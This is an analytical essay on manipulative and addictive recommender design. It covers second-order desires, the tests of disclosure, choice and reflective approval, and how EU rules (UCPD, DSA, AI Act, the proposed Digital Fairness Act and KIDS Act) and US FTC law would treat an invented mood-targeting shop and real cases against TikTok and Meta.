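
### Wanting to want something else

Ruth watches videos in bed until one in the morning most nights and wishes she didn't. She knows that the feed favours long viewing, and she knows where to turn it off. The company passes the tests of disclosure and choice, but something still seems wrong.

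In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of situations like Ruth's. Her desire to see the next video is a first-order desire, and her wish to be rid of it is a second-order desire, because it is about another desire. Frankfurt cared most about which desires people want to act on. Ruth might not mind feeling tempted at midnight if she then put the phone down. When she keeps watching, she is like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who is moved by a craving he would rather not act on.

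Ruth's neighbour comes home from a late shift, watches the same videos for just as long and is content. The feed's records of the two women look alike. Brown gives a similar example of a woman who stops at a video for twelve seconds. She may want more videos like it, think it a waste of time, hate it, or have looked away because her husband was talking to her. Brown concludes that feeds built on such signals frustrate second-order desires by design.

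Viewing time does not reveal users' second-order desires, but other behaviour can. Most people who received the time-limit tool in Allcott and colleagues' experiment chose to use it. Setting a limit reveals a second-order desire fairly clearly, and a platform can learn about such desires if it gives people a way to act on them.

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, apply the idea to feeds that change people's tastes. One of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. A recommender that gradually changed that taste by showing good recipes would be helping. Yet Carroll and colleagues' method might penalise it for changing a preference, and Farquhar and colleagues' method would remove its incentive to try. Ashton and Franklin argue that knowing what caused a change isn't enough to tell whether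 it is welcome. To respect people's autonomy, a system must also know which preferences they want to have and how they are willing to have them changed.

One proposal is that a recommender could ask for consent before showing something likely to change a user's tastes, much like the warnings given before films. But the recommender would have to predict how an item will affect a particular user, which nobody can yet do reliably, whereas a film warning only has to describe the film.

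### Approval that the feed produced

A user's approval means little if the influence produced it. The woman whose streaming service played her the same chart hits until she liked them may say a year later that she is glad to like them. Ashton and Franklin accept that a recommender could change what people want to want and then follow their new wishes, but they think such wishes are relatively stable. A fast-food restaurant, for example, may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy. How easily a feed could change that wish is an open question.

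Asking people in advance avoids this problem, but this version of the test would rule out many changes that people are later grateful for. Someone who has never heard an opera, for example, has little basis for saying whether she would welcome becoming an opera lover.

In 1991 the philosopher John Christman proposed asking whether a person would have resisted the process by which she developed a desire if she had paid attention to it. A listener who discovers a guitarist from Mali is unlikely to mind that the service matched him to her taste, but she might well mind if she learned that it had played her chart hits because they made her easier to predict. She can judge this only if she knows what the service did, so this test partly depends on disclosure.

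A company could reduce the problem further by asking people whom the feed hasn't yet influenced. It could assign new users to two feeds at random, observe how the first group's tastes change, and ask the second group whether they would welcome the same change. Their answers might still be mistaken, but the first feed wouldn't have produced them.

### Who decides what users really want

A company that takes second-order desires seriously may start to overrule people. If it concludes that Ruth really wants to sleep, it could quietly fill her feed with dull videos after eleven. But on some nights she may be awake to feed a baby.

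Isaiah Berlin warned in 1958 that rulers who believe they know people's "real" selves can ignore what those people say and bully them in the name of their own freedom. The warning also applies to a platform company with a theory about what its billion users truly want.

Second-order desires can also come from shame. Brown describes Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters. Someone taught to be ashamed of such feelings might sincerely ask a feed to hide everything that stirred them. Hiding it would satisfy that person's second-order desire but might prevent self-understanding. Stated wishes can also be narrow in more ordinary ways. When posts were ranked by what Twitter users said they wanted, the ranking mostly removed posts from the other political side.

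The paternalism objection is strong against a feed that guesses at people's deeper wishes and acts on them in secret. It is much weaker when a user sets her own limit at breakfast and the app enforces it at midnight, because she is overruling herself and can change the limit the next morning.

### Which test catches which failure

The three tests give different results when applied to particular cases. The last column assumes that someone has told the user what happened.

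| What goes wrong | Was she told? | Could she choose otherwise? | Would she approve on reflection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A booking site puts hotel C first for its commission without saying so | Catches it | Misses it if she can scroll down to hotel A | Catches it |
| An app openly resets her choice of feed every time she closes it | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it if she wanted the choice to last |
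| A video feed that she understands and can turn off keeps Ruth awake | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it |
| A music service secretly shifts her taste towards songs that suit the company | Catches it | Misses it if she can play other songs | May miss it if the service has also changed what she approves of |
| A feed secretly bores Ruth so that she goes to sleep | Catches it | Misses it if she can use another app | Misses it if she is grateful |

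Disclosure works best where one missing fact would change the user's decision, as with the hotel's commission. It does little for Ruth, who already knows the relevant facts at midnight. Only the approval test covers her case, but it is also the hardest to enforce. A regulator can read a platform's terms or check whether a setting stays in place after the app is closed, but someone has to ask Ruth, preferably in the morning, what she would approve of.

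## Legal bans on manipulation and what must be proved

A law that bans manipulation must specify what an authority has to prove, even though philosophers can leave the definition open. Three European Union laws already contain such bans, and the European Commission proposed another in November 2026. They differ in who must obey them, which techniques they cover, whether the influence must be intentional, how strongly it must affect a decision, and whether it must cause harm.

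An invented example shows how much these differences matter. An online shop sells its own stock of clothes and household goods. It uses software to guess from late visits, slow scrolling and other habits when a customer is in a low mood. On those evenings, it fills the customer's "recommended for you" row with chocolates, scented candles and shoes, which people in that mood tend to buy on impulse. Before adopting this list, the shop tested it on a random half of its customers.

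| | Bought something from the usual list | Bought something from the low-mood list |
|---|---|---|
| Customers the software judged to be in a low mood | 5% | 8% |
| Other customers | 5% | 5.5% |

At least three in eight low-mood customers who bought from the new list would have bought nothing from the usual one. Low-mood customers also returned 30% of what they bought from the new list, compared with 10% from the usual one.

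### When a recommendation interferes with a contract

Private law, which governs contracts between people and businesses, lets traders pursue their own interests and try to persuade customers. A shop, for example, may choose what to display in its window. On this view, a recommendation becomes manipulative when it interferes with a customer's freedom to choose which contracts to make.

A recommender system can manipulate a user by relying on a hidden criterion she wouldn't expect, such as a commission. It can exploit an emotion the software has detected at that moment. It can also remind her of a debt or an illness while she is reading about something else, and offer a product that promises relief. Showing her similar products or an accurate list of bestsellers does none of these things.

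The shop's list exploits an emotion, and a short explanation wouldn't change that. If the shop told a customer that it was recommending chocolate because she seemed sad, she still wouldn't know that it was counting on sad people to think less before they buy, and few shops would tell her.

Contract law does little to help her. She can get out of a contract if she proves that the seller deceived her, but the shop has told her nothing false about the candle. EU law lets her return most online purchases within 14 days, though she may have to pay the postage. Both remedies also require her to suspect that something is wrong, so her protection depends largely on what public authorities can prove.

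### The general test in consumer law

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD), adopted in 2005, applies to any trader who targets consumers in the EU, online or offline. Under its general test, in Article 5, a practice is unfair if it falls short of "professional diligence" (the skill and care that people can reasonably expect from an honest trader) and materially distorts the average consumer's economic behaviour, or is likely to.

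A practice materially distorts behaviour if it appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and so leads them to make a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have made. An authority doesn't have to prove that the trader intended the distortion or that anyone lost money.

The shop's experiment is good evidence that the list changed decisions. It is weaker evidence of impairment, because a list that suited people better would also sell more. But such a list would probably not work six times as well on people in a low mood, and its buyers would not return three times as much. An authority that obtained these figures would have a fairly strong case, but without them it would have little more than a suspicion.

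The average consumer is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect", a description that does not fit someone buying shoes at midnight to cheer herself up very well. But if a trader directs a practice at a particular group, the test considers an average member of that group. The shop targeted people in a low mood, so an authority could ask how an average person in that mood would respond. The directive also has a special rule for vulnerable groups, but it mentions only mental or physical infirmity, age and credulity.

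In November 2024 the EU's Court of Justice accepted that biases can impair people's decisions, but it kept the idea of the average consumer. The case concerned Compass Banca, an Italian lender that offered customers a loan and an unrelated insurance policy at the same time. The court ruled that doing so was not aggressive or unfair in itself, so an authority still has to prove what a particular presentation does to people. BEUC, the main European consumer organisation, asked lawmakers in its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) to redefine the average consumer, because anyone can be vulnerable online.

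The directive separately bans aggressive practices, including "undue influence", which means exploiting a position of power to put pressure on a consumer. One factor is whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement. The Commission's 2021 guidance suggests that using people's vulnerabilities to sell to them can count as undue influence. One of its examples is a trader who targets emotional advertisements at a teenager in a vulnerable mood.

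This reading is generous, because putting chocolate at the top of a page applies little pressure and an ordinary bad evening is barely a misfortune. The guidance doesn't bind courts, so the general test is a safer basis for a case against the shop.

An authority could also argue that the shop misled customers by hiding why it chose the products. That would be easier to prove, but the shop might then be able to comply by giving a vague explanation about "your recent activity".

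Authorities have had more success against visible pressure tactics than against rankings. In 2024 the Dutch consumer authority fined Epic Games about €1.1 million because its video game *Fortnite* urged children to buy items and displayed misleading countdown timers. The authority could see the timers on screen, but it would need a shop's data to establish why the shop recommended a particular product to a particular customer.

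### The Digital Services Act and its exception

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) looks like a more direct ban. It forbids online platforms from designing, organising or operating their interfaces in a way that "deceives or manipulates" users, or otherwise materially distorts or impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. An authority does not have to prove harm. It also does not have to prove intent, because the law's preamble says that such designs may distort or impair users' decisions "on purpose or in effect".

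The article exempts small companies and covers only platforms, which publish material supplied by others. The hypothetical shop sells its own stock, so the ban doesn't apply to it.

If the shop became a marketplace for other sellers, a different limit on Article 25 would matter. The article doesn't apply to practices "covered by" the UCPD or by EU data protection law. If "covered" means everything within the UCPD's scope, nearly all selling to consumers falls outside Article 25. If it means only what the UCPD forbids, Article 25 would apply to practices that consumer law allows.

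The exception still allows decisions on matters that have little to do with buying. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because its blue tick misled users about which accounts it had verified. It had earlier accused Meta of using confusing designs that discouraged people from reporting illegal content. Both cases concern labels and menus. It is still unclear whether ranking is part of how a platform "operates" its interface, though the law's wording seems broad enough to include it.

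### The AI Act

The AI Act forbids a narrower set of practices and carries higher fines. Its Article 5 bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* by the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's digital regulator. The bans cover both companies that supply AI systems and companies that use them, so the shop could be liable even if it had bought its mood software from someone else.

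Article 5(1)(a) concerns systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". An authority must prove four things:

- The system used such a technique.
- The technique had the aim or the effect of appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision.
- It led them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- It caused significant harm, or was reasonably likely to.

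The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 interpret "purposefully" loosely, although the word seems to require intent. A system can meet this requirement if it learned manipulative techniques in training, even though nobody wanted it to. The preamble adds that nobody has to intend the harm. A company therefore can't defend itself simply by arguing that its algorithm has no intentions.

The guidelines distinguish manipulation from "lawful persuasion". According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a system probably uses lawful persuasion if it works transparently, helps people give free and informed consent, and complies with other relevant laws. Personalised recommendations can meet these conditions when users understand and control them. Requiring compliance with other laws makes the test partly circular, because an authority may have to decide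 whether a shop broke consumer law before it can decide whether its recommendations were lawful persuasion.

The shop's list isn't transparent, and the shop chose it because low-mood customers buy impulsively, so the first three elements are arguable. The case would probably fail on harm, because a €30 candle that a customer regrets is not a significant loss. In an example from the guidelines, a music service detects listeners' moods and chooses songs to match, while limiting depressing ones. Under the guidelines, this is acceptable because it is unlikely to do significant harm.

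But harm can build up over time. If, over a winter, the same list led a customer to spend €5,000 she didn't have, the authority might succeed. It would need her account history and evidence that the list caused much of the spending.

Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if they materially distort behaviour and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The ban doesn't require a deceptive technique. Inside Privacy reports that the guidelines' examples include systems whose unpredictable rewards encourage excessive play. Low mood is not a listed vulnerability. Severe depression might count as a disability, and heavy debt as an economic situation, but the authority would have to show that the system exploited that condition and not just sadness.

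Companies that break Article 5 face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* tells authorities to interpret the bans narrowly because the penalties are so severe. The guidelines also say that a practice the AI Act allows may still break consumer law. They exempt research done before a product's release, but not a trial on real customers, such as the shop's.

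Other parts of the AI Act add little here. The guidelines class most emotion-recognition systems as high-risk where the Act doesn't ban them. But the Act defines these as systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as a face or voice, so the definition doesn't cover the shop, which infers moods from clicks and the time of day. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says that supervision is highly fragmented, which makes it harder to predict how authorities will treat borderline cases.

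### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (DFA, 2026), a proposal published on 11 November, would repeal the UCPD but keep its general test and its rules on misleading and aggressive practices. Because the DFA would apply directly in every member state, the Commission could enforce parts of it itself, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have yet to take positions on the proposal, and the rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force.

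Article 10 of the Digital Fairness Act (DFA) would forbid traders to design, organise or operate online interfaces "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or to otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that this closely follows the DSA but applies to every trader with an online interface. It would therefore cover the shop. A *likely* effect would be enough under the DFA, whereas the DSA forbids an interface that "deceives or manipulates".

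The authority would still have to persuade a court that choosing products by mood counts as designing or operating an interface. It would also have to show that the list was likely to manipulate people, not just interest them. The experiment would help show this, as it would under the UCPD. Article 10 would make the case somewhat easier, but the authority would still need the shop's data.

The DFA would also add ten digital practices to the list of those that are always unfair. An authority would need to prove only that the trader did what the list describes, not that it affected consumers. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) names fake notifications, needlessly complicated ways to refuse, and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (Euronews, 2026) mentions free trials that quietly become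 paid subscriptions. None of these descriptions fits the shop, whose own list has no fake message and no obstacle to leaving.

#### Scrolling as a consumer decision

Article 3(3) would state that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision. The Commission's 2021 guidance already treats scrolling through a feed this way, but a court can disregard guidance. If the shop's list kept a customer browsing until two in the morning, an authority could argue that the list had distorted a transactional decision even if she bought nothing.

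This matters more for video feeds, where people rarely buy anything. When a company earns its money from viewing time, viewers supply what it sells. Contract law therefore arguably has a reason to protect their choice of another song or video, even though that choice commits nobody to a contract. The authority would still have to show that the feed impaired a viewer's decision to stay. The DFA has separate rules on features that encourage excessive use.

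#### A wider idea of vulnerability

Under Article 5(3), consumers could count as vulnerable if they are disabled, very young or old, or easily taken in, or if something in their lives is serious enough to cloud their judgement. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), four specialists in consumer law welcome the recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances and not just from belonging to a category.

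The legal definition of vulnerability is still hard to meet. A bereavement or the loss of a job could qualify, but a bad evening probably wouldn't. The shop could therefore exploit ordinary sadness even if nobody in its target group is legally vulnerable.

Two more specific articles have similar gaps. Article 12 would ban advertising that uses profiles containing sensitive data, such as data about health. A diagnosis of depression is health data, but a guess about someone's mood may not be, and a shop's own recommendations may not count as advertising. Article 13 would ban some harmful personalised prices for vulnerable people, but the shop charges everybody the same. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission's impact assessment had favoured a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but Article 12 doesn't include one.

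### Objections from lawyers and industry

Sibony and colleagues object to calling the act "digital" because it would also govern ordinary shops. They support letting the Commission update the list of banned practices without a new law, but think this power should cover the whole list, not just its digital part. Otherwise, a trader could take a practice banned online and use it in a shop until lawmakers acted. The power also raises a constitutional question, since EU law reserves the essential parts of legislation for Parliament and the Council.

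Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the digital rights network EDRi, likes the list because authorities have spent years assessing designs case by case while the designs spread. She finds the relationship between Article 10, older consumer law and the DSA unclear. Under the proposal, references to the UCPD in other laws would become references to the DFA. Read literally, this would extend the DSA's exception to whatever the DFA covers, including Article 10. Consumer authorities would then handle most manipulation of shoppers on platforms, while the DSA would still cover matters such as reporting illegal content.

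The DSA Observatory's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) had proposed going further, with a standard of "digital professional diligence" that traders would breach by exploiting digital vulnerability. This standard would suit the low-mood case well, because an authority could focus on how the shop used its knowledge instead of proving how each customer would otherwise have behaved.

Industry groups say the EU already has enough rules. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, argues that the proposed Digital Fairness Act duplicates laws that authorities have yet to enforce consistently and would put several regulators in charge of similar practices (Peters, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules*). Duplication is a fair concern for large platforms, but less so for the invented shop, which the DSA doesn't cover.

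CCIA also warns that a ban on repeatedly asking people to reconsider could prohibit reminders to switch on extra login security. This is a sensible point about drafting, and a narrow exception would fix it. Svenskt Näringsliv, a Swedish business federation, complains more broadly in *Digital Fairness Act Risks Adding Unnecessary Red Tape* that the rules would bind any firm that sells to consumers online, not just the technology giants.

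Industry also objects on privacy grounds. CCIA's *Protecting Vulnerable Consumers Online* (2026) reports a discussion in which many participants feared that companies would have to collect more sensitive data to find out who is vulnerable. Under Articles 12 and 13, traders need not process extra data for that purpose. The general rule on vulnerability is less reassuring, because traders are expected to foresee vulnerabilities when they reasonably can. But the objection doesn't help the shop, which has already inferred who is sad and only has to stop using that inference.

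### The American standard

US federal law has no general ban on manipulation, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Neither test requires proof of intent.

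The FTC could call "recommended for you" deceptive if customers take it to mean that the shop chose products to suit their tastes. The shop would reply that, in a sense, it did choose them for the customer. An unfairness case would depend on injury. A small loss to many people can be substantial, so the FTC could add up the losses from thousands of unwanted candles. This makes substantial injury easier to prove than significant harm under the AI Act. But emotional harm alone rarely counts, and the shop would argue that customers can avoid the loss by closing the page or returning the candle.

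The FTC also applied this standard to Epic Games, which agreed in 2022 to pay $245 million over designs that the FTC said had led *Fortnite* players to make unwanted purchases, for example through confusing buttons. Being charged after pressing the wrong button is a much more obvious injury than choosing to buy a candle when sad.

### The tests and the theories

The table sets out what an authority has to prove under each rule. The DFA's entry describes the proposal.

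| Rule | Who must obey | Technique | Must anyone intend it? | Effect on decisions | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCPD, general test | Traders dealing with consumers | Anything short of professional diligence | No | Likely to impair an informed decision and change it | None required |
| DSA, Article 25 | Online platforms, except small ones | Interface design, if other law doesn't cover it | No | Deceives, manipulates or impairs free and informed decisions | None required |
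| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Suppliers and users of AI systems | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive | The technique must be purposeful, on a loose reading | Impairs an informed decision and changes it | Significant, at least likely |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Suppliers and users of AI systems | Exploiting age, disability or social or economic situation | No | Materially distorts behaviour | Significant, at least likely |
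| DFA, Article 10 | Traders with online interfaces | Interface design | No | Likely to deceive, manipulate or materially distort | None required |
| US unfairness | Most businesses | Any | No | No separate test | Substantial, hard to avoid and not outweighed |
| US deception | Most businesses | Misleading claims, omissions or practices | No | Likely to matter to a reasonable person's choice | None beyond that |

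Sunstein's account, on which manipulation does not "sufficiently" engage people's capacity to reflect, comes closest to the UCPD, the DSA and Article 10 of the DFA. All of them concern what an influence does to someone's ability to decide. The legal term "appreciably" is as vague as his "sufficiently", but the law at least adds the question of whether people would have decided differently, which an experiment can help answer.

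The AI Act's ban on subliminal and purposefully manipulative techniques is closer to the hidden-influence view of Susser and colleagues, and its ban on exploiting vulnerabilities covers the other half of their definition. But their definition doesn't require harm, while these bans apply only when significant harm is at least likely. The shop's list could therefore clearly be manipulation under their definition and still be legal under Article 5.

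European and American rules against misleading consumers resemble Noggle's idea of trickery, but he judges an influence by what the influencer believes, while the rules depend on what consumers are likely to believe. A seller who sincerely repeats a false claim may therefore break the law without being a manipulator on Noggle's account. American unfairness law has little to do with manipulation, because it would apply equally to a hidden trick and an open nuisance that did the same damage. The DFA's list of banned practices doesn't depend on any theory, so it is the easiest of these rules to enforce but also the easiest to design around.

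No law adopts Klenk's view that influence is manipulative when the influencer doesn't care whether it shows people reasons. Such a law would forbid pleasant music in shops. The closest legal standard is professional diligence, which judges traders by how an honest trader would treat customers. An honest trader could play music all day, but probably wouldn't wait until customers were sad before offering them candles.

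## Addictive design and the duty to reduce the risks of feeds

To enforce a ban on manipulation, an authority must show how a practice affected people's decisions. That is hard with a feed, where a user makes hundreds of small decisions in an evening and few of them look like mistakes. The European Union has a second approach that doesn't require proof of manipulation. The largest platforms must assess the harm their designs may do across all their users, and reduce it. The European Commission can act against a platform that does either badly, without waiting for harm to occur or proving what the platform intended.

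Much of this law now concerns addictive design, meaning features said to cause excessive or compulsive use, such as infinite scroll, autoplay and highly personalised feeds.

### Assessing and reducing risk

Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act apply only to very large platforms and search engines. Article 34 requires them to assess "systemic risks" at least once a year, and again before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include illegal content, damage to elections, harm to minors and serious harm to anyone's physical or mental well-being. A platform must consider how likely and severe each harm is, and whether its recommender system contributes to it.

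Article 35 requires platforms to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against these risks. It suggests several, including changes to the interface and the recommender system, but largely leaves the choice to the platform.

If a change to a feed gives one user in 500 a serious sleep problem, hardly any of the affected users could prove that the feed was to blame, however many there are. A duty to assess risk can deal with this kind of harm much better than a rule that focuses on one person's decision.

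Neither article mentions addiction. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, point out that the term "addictive design" first appeared in the operative provisions of two EU legislative proposals from autumn 2026. The DSA's preamble mentions interfaces that may stimulate "behavioural addictions", but a preamble only helps people interpret a law. The Commission therefore has to argue that addictive features threaten users' well-being.

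A preliminary finding sets out the Commission's case against a company. The company may read the file and reply, and the Commission consults a board of national regulators. The Commission can decide that the company broke the law only after these steps, and can then fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. The Commission issued three preliminary findings about feeds in 2026, and none had led to a decision by mid-November.

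The European Commission has closed one related case. In April 2024 it opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, a version of the app that gave users points for watching and liking videos. TikTok withdrew the rewards from the EU and promised not to bring them back, and the Commission made that promise legally binding in August. The case ended without a finding that TikTok had broken the law.

### Endless feeds

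| | TikTok, 6 February 2026 | Facebook and Instagram, 10 July 2026 | TikTok, 6 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the Commission objects to | Infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations | The same four features | Repeated recommendations of similar videos on subjects such as sadness and body image |
| What it wants | Infinite scroll disabled over time, effective screen-time breaks (including at night) and a changed recommender | Autoplay and infinite scroll off by default, effective breaks and a recommender less focused on engagement | Recommendations based on what users say they want, not on how long they watch |

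The reasoning in the first two cases is nearly identical. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok keeps "rewarding" users with new videos, which feeds the urge to scroll and puts their brains into "autopilot mode". In the two-selves model, this would be the impulsive self acting. The Commission says research shows that this may lead to compulsive behaviour and weaken self-control, though its announcement names no studies.

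The Commission accuses TikTok of disregarding signs of compulsive use when it assessed risks, such as how often people open the app and how long minors spend on it at night. It also says TikTok relied on weak remedies, with screen-time tools that users can easily dismiss and parental controls that require time and skill from parents.

Meta made similar mistakes, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026). Teenagers could dismiss even the time limits that were on by default, and Meta put some of its advice on a separate "safety centre" page. The Commission also says Meta overlooked how optimising formats such as reels and stories could lead to compulsive use.

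Night-time use is a better sign than total viewing time that people are staying longer than they meant to, as a 14-year-old on Instagram at two in the morning probably has. But the Commission hasn't published the figures on night-time use, so outsiders can't judge how common it is. The time-limit tool in the self-control experiment reduced people's use of social apps, so such tools can work, but the Commission's complaint depends on how the particular tools at issue work.

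*The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that TikTok called the February findings a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform". Meta was more specific, saying the findings "don't accurately take into account the significant steps we've taken to protect teens", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta found to breach EU laws with ‘addictive’ Instagram, Facebook designs* (2026). Those steps may be better than the Commission thinks, but they would do little for the vulnerable adults the findings also cover.

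Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) describes the legal basis for the Meta finding as contestable and the announcement as partly symbolic. The remedies are perhaps the weakest point because Article 35 lets platforms choose their own measures. The Commission may therefore find it easier to show that Meta's measures fail than to insist on a particular replacement.

### Rabbit holes

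The November finding goes further because it concerns which content the recommender selects. "The more a user interacts with a certain type of content," the more of it TikTok recommends, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. The Commission calls the result a rabbit hole and thinks it can damage people's mental health when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image.

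Martin (2026) reported in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials deliberately studied videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules, such as those in the "what I eat in a day" trend. One such video may well be harmless, but officials say that hundreds or thousands in a row are not.

Repetition can build up quickly. Suppose 5% of a girl's feed is sad videos, and she watches each for twice as long as other videos. Every night, the system sets the next day's share of sad videos to match their share of her viewing time that day.

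| Day | Share of sad videos |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 3 | 17% |
| 4 | 30% |
| 5 | 46% |
| 6 | 63% |
| 7 | 77% |

The ratio of sad videos to other videos in the user's feed doubles every day. She never asked for the sad videos, and she may have paused on them because they upset her. If pressing "not interested" halves the ratio once, it undoes only one day's growth.

A real feed is far more complicated and has safeguards. The Commission says TikTok's safeguards don't work. It says the app's technique for varying the feed is ineffective, refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and the "not interested" button stops working after a while. Mozilla's earlier test found that a similar button on YouTube had little effect.

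Officials told reporters that they had obtained internal documents and data, and had analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They said they didn't need the exact algorithm. Investigators who only have to show what a feed does can avoid most of the argument over what the software is meant to do. However, the officials are keeping their test methods secret so that platforms can't prepare for them, which makes it hard for independent researchers to check the results.

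Amnesty International had similarly found that a child's account could go from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, some about suicidal thoughts, in less than an hour, according to *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026). Tests like this can show that a feed will produce a rabbit hole, but not how many real teenagers end up in one or how much it harms them.

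Officials say TikTok had identified some of these problems in its own risk assessments. Martin also describes the case of Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. An internal TikTok review, reported by Bloomberg, showed that he was in a control group of about 10% of users, from whom TikTok had withheld changes meant to prevent such repetition. A company needs a comparison to learn whether a safeguard works, but a control group that large leaves many people exposed to a risk the company already suspects.

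TikTok replied that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and that it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. The company can now examine the evidence and answer formally.

Under the Commission's remedy, a widow who asks for videos about grief could still have them, but a girl who merely pauses on one would not get fifty more. Stated preferences are also an imperfect guide, however. A girl with an eating disorder might well ask for videos about dieting, and a recommender that showed them to her would satisfy the remedy in the table and still worsen her illness. The platform would therefore also need to limit repetition.

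### Stricter rules for children

In September 2026 the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would turn part of this general duty into specific rules for users under 18. Officials told reporters that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired the act's provision on engagement signals.

Article 9 would ban social media and video-sharing platforms from using designs "intended or likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors" (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*). The word "likely" means nobody would have to prove intent. Article 9 lists autoplay and endless feeds without meaningful breaks, notifications that draw minors back, rewards for posting or livestreaming, and features that make minors lose a benefit unless they return regularly.

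According to *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts* (Rijo, 2026), Article 10 would require recommender systems to give most weight to what minors say they want and to switch off by default any recommendations based on implicit signals of engagement. By default, the time the girl in the example spent on a sad video would no longer affect her recommendations. The systems could not use personal data from outside the service, and providers would have to measure quality, safety and effects on mental health.

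The proposal would also bar children under 15 from opening their own accounts on services with certain risky features. Rijo considers the list of features close to a description of any mainstream platform. Parents could set up limited accounts for 13- and 14-year-olds, capped at an hour a day.

In *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*, Dreyer explains why the proposal regulates design and hardly mentions content. National governments have traditionally judged what is suitable for children, as part of their power over culture. Autoplay works the same way in every country, so the Commission can regulate it under the EU's power over the internal market.

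The rules could affect adults too. Galissaire notes that a service must apply them unless it has established that a user is over 18. Adults who refuse to prove their age might therefore get the children's feed, though some of them would probably prefer it.

The KIDS Act needs the agreement of the European Parliament and national governments. Parliament had already called for the most harmful addictive practices to be banned and for others to be off by default for minors, according to its *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*.

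### An off switch for everyone else

Article 17 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would cover consumers of all ages. It recognises that autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, rewards for daily use ("streaks") and some interactions with AI can encourage compulsive or excessive use. It would mostly require companies to let people switch these features off. The rule is separate from the act's general ban on manipulative interfaces. According to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026), the act would apply to streaming services, online shops and games as well as social media. The article also mentions an option to disable pop-ups that encourage extra purchases.

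Domínguez de Olazábal of EDRi objects that this leaves the work to users, and compares it to cookie banners, which companies made hard to navigate. She also fears that companies will use the switch to defend themselves against charges of manipulation, and wants the law to rule that out. The Commission considered requiring companies to leave addictive features off until a user turned them on, but rejected this partly because it would disrupt business models and people's enjoyment. Yet in its consultation, 58% of those who supported EU action on addictive design wanted to choose such features for themselves.

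The best argument against turning features such as autoplay off by default is that many adults like them. Suppose 40 of 100 viewers would prefer autoplay off, 60 would prefer it on, and only one in ten ever changes a setting. Starting with autoplay on would leave 36 people with a feature they don't want, while starting with it off would leave 54 without a feature they do want. Cookie banners are also a doubtful argument for asking users first, because companies design them to obtain consent, and a company that needed permission for autoplay would have a strong reason to keep asking.

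However, counting people leaves out how much harm each mistake does. Having to press a button between episodes is a smaller harm than the hour's sleep a viewer may lose if she can't stop watching. That favours leaving autoplay off, at least late at night. The DFA's proposed ban on repeatedly asking people to reverse a decision would also limit the nagging. On balance, EDRi's objection seems right about autoplay and endless scrolling, which take seconds to turn back on. It is less convincing for personalised recommendations, because a new user may not know what she would be missing.

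### Whether anyone is addicted

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), an American think tank, disputes the category of addictive features, arguing that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that no clinical evidence shows these features cause addiction. It adds that if addictive features were defined by "compulsive" or "excessive" use, it would be unclear whether absorbing books and television programmes were addictive too.

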